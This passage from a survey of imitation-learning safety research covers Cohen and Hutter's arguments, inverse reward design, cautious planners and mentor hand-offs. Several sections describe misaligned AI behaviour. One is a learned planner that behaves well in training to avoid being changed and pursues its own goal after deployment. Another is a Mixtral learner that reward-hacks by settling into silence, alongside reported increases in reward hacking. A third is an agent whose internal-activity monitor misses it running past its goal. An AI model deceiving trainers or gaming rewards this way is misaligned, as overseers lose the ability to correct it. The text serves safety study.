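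Another objection adapts an argument by Hubinger and others (2019). Training might produce a planner inside the network that has its own goal and knows it is in training. The planner would imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal once developers deployed the system. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, an imitator never observes its outputs changing the outside world during training, so an internal planner has no need to model a world that continues after each prediction. Second, while the planner behaves well, it only approves the output of whatever part of the network predicts human behaviour. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that the second reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

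*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view of imitation. People have goals, including self-preservation and power, and a model trained on human text can absorb them along with malicious behaviour. The danger grows if the model can act much faster and on a larger scale than the people it learned from. This weakens the argument from history, because people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they lacked the means. The objection doesn't apply to the premise that few people would accept extinction.

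### Krueger's objection

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that accurate imitation could itself produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the human planning process, but probably not exactly that process. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the learner infers a version of the same process with no limit. The result could be a planner with different aims, which might seek power or resources to achieve them.

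This is the same problem of ambiguous rewards, but in a system that nobody designed to infer a reward. Krueger was very unsure how serious the problem is. The errors might be fairly harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter treat the objection as a claim that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Perfect planning in the dangerous sense would also include taking over the world to ensure success. Even the most thorough human work does not resemble that, so the recordings should rule out such a model.

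The reply is convincing when the difference would show up in the recordings. Suppose an office worker plans a year ahead. A copy that planned a century ahead would make different choices about savings or training, and these would not match the recordings. But if the recorded choices rarely have effects beyond a year, a copy with either planning horizon would fit them almost equally well, and the two would act differently only when a new situation offers a distant gain. Neither Krueger nor Cohen and Hutter offer experiments. They disagree about what will be simple for future learning systems, and current systems provide only indirect evidence.

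### Reinforcement learning on top of imitation

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't extend to systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, since they consider such systems seriously dangerous. Many language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and developers add a penalty for behaving too differently from the model trained only to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues explain why this penalty may fail in unfamiliar situations.

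One analysis uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. In one of these explanations, the person acts normally until some new event, then switches to a simple strategy for maximising reward. Recordings made before the event can't rule this out. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this explanation keeps about a millionth of the weight of the normal one, however much earlier data there is. An imitator acting alone would almost never follow it. But a reinforcement learner can search for such behaviour, and it incurs the penalty for that improbability only once, at the switch.

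In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, the learner played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a student's replies sounded. Its total penalty for departing from the imitator was capped at 10 units in one condition and 20 in the other. A cap of 10 lets a learner always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. The learner found that if the teacher wrote nothing, the student often wrote nothing too, which the scoring program rated as neutral. It settled into mutual silence with the cap of 20 and partly did so with the cap of 10. A language model that compared the transcripts judged the original imitator's teaching better 89 per cent of the time with the cap of 20 and 85 per cent with the cap of 10.

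Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show a learner planning to escape control, which remains a theoretical concern.

An imitator can also ask for help instead of guessing. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model of a driver assigns probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to swerving, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.7, the imitator brakes with probability 0.3, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.6.

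They proved that events very unlikely under the person's control stay unlikely under the imitator's, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. The proof requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates. In a small simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for demanding clients, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Nobody yet knows how to apply the method faithfully to a large language model.

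### A stated reward as evidence

An imitator that only does what its demonstrators might do is unlikely to surpass them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises this objection but grants that imitation has safety benefits. A planner that pursues an inferred reward might do better than its teachers, but it needs protection in case that reward is wrong in new situations. One proposal is to keep the planner uncertain about the reward, so that it can avoid risky states or ask what the person wants.

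Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across. Inverse reward design instead treats the stated reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the places the engineer had in mind:

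1. The robot plans with the stated reward in the training environment and calculates the average feature totals, φ̃, of the resulting behaviour.
2. It considers many candidate true rewards w. Each one is likely to the extent that this behaviour scores well under it, compared with the alternatives:

   P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

3. In the new environment, it samples candidates from this distribution and gives each state the lowest score that any of them assigns.
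4. It chooses the path with the highest total.

P(w) is the robot's initial belief about the reward, β reflects how skilled the engineer is assumed to be, and Z(w) measures how well the alternatives would score under w. If the training environment has no lava, every path there has a lava total of zero, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the comparison. Large penalties for lava remain as likely as at the start, and the planner avoids it. One version of the calculation amounts to treating the planned behaviour as β demonstrations and applying maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so the same caution can be used with recordings of a person.

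The worst-case score needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each state with the average features from training. They then tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, and could do so even without a lava detector and with only 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier had to label each square as dirt, grass or target first, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

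These tests used a simulated engineer, so they don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistake the method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

### Later tests of caution

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) planned cautiously with rewards inferred from demonstrations. In one small example, a robot could reach its goal sooner by crossing a square of unknown value. The demonstration was consistent with either crossing the square or going round it. When the robot planned with the average of the plausible rewards, it valued the short cut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the short cut's value fell to 2.7 and the robot took the detour.

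They also ran a larger test on 100 random 64-square grids, with five short demonstrations on each. The ordinary planner maximised the average reward, while the cautious one maximised its average result over the least favourable tenth of the plausible rewards. In the table, random actions score 0, and 100 is the best possible score under the true reward. ValueWalk is a slow but accurate way of estimating which rewards are plausible, QVIRL is the faster method that Bajgar and colleagues propose, and AVRIL is an older fast method.

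| Estimation method | True reward, ordinary planner | True reward, cautious planner | Least favourable tenth, ordinary planner | Least favourable tenth, cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference when the estimates were good. It helped a great deal with AVRIL, whose estimates were poor and overconfident, but AVRIL with caution still performed much worse than the better methods did without it.

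*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning models close to a trusted reference model while they learned from recorded data increased reward hacking when they later learned from their own output. Developers often train language models in this conservative way because they assume it makes later training safer.

A planner can also hand over control when it is uncertain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a planner that normally receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a large loss in any new situation. If the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. A 2 per cent chance of losing 100 is enough, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the planner eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that it never triggers a simple kind of event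 that no mentor has triggered before. The proofs apply to an ideal planner that no computer can run exactly.

Real agents may not notice that a situation is new. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask another agent, trained with coins in random places, for help when it was unsure which action to take. Help improved the results, but the first agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. A separate anomaly detector, which looked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network, did no better than random asking.

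Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The controller given the game image asked only when the coin was visible, while the one given the agent's internal activity asked near ledges, regardless of the coin. The agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because it could earn full reward in training without doing so. A safeguard based on that activity would not have detected that the agent was about to run past its goal.
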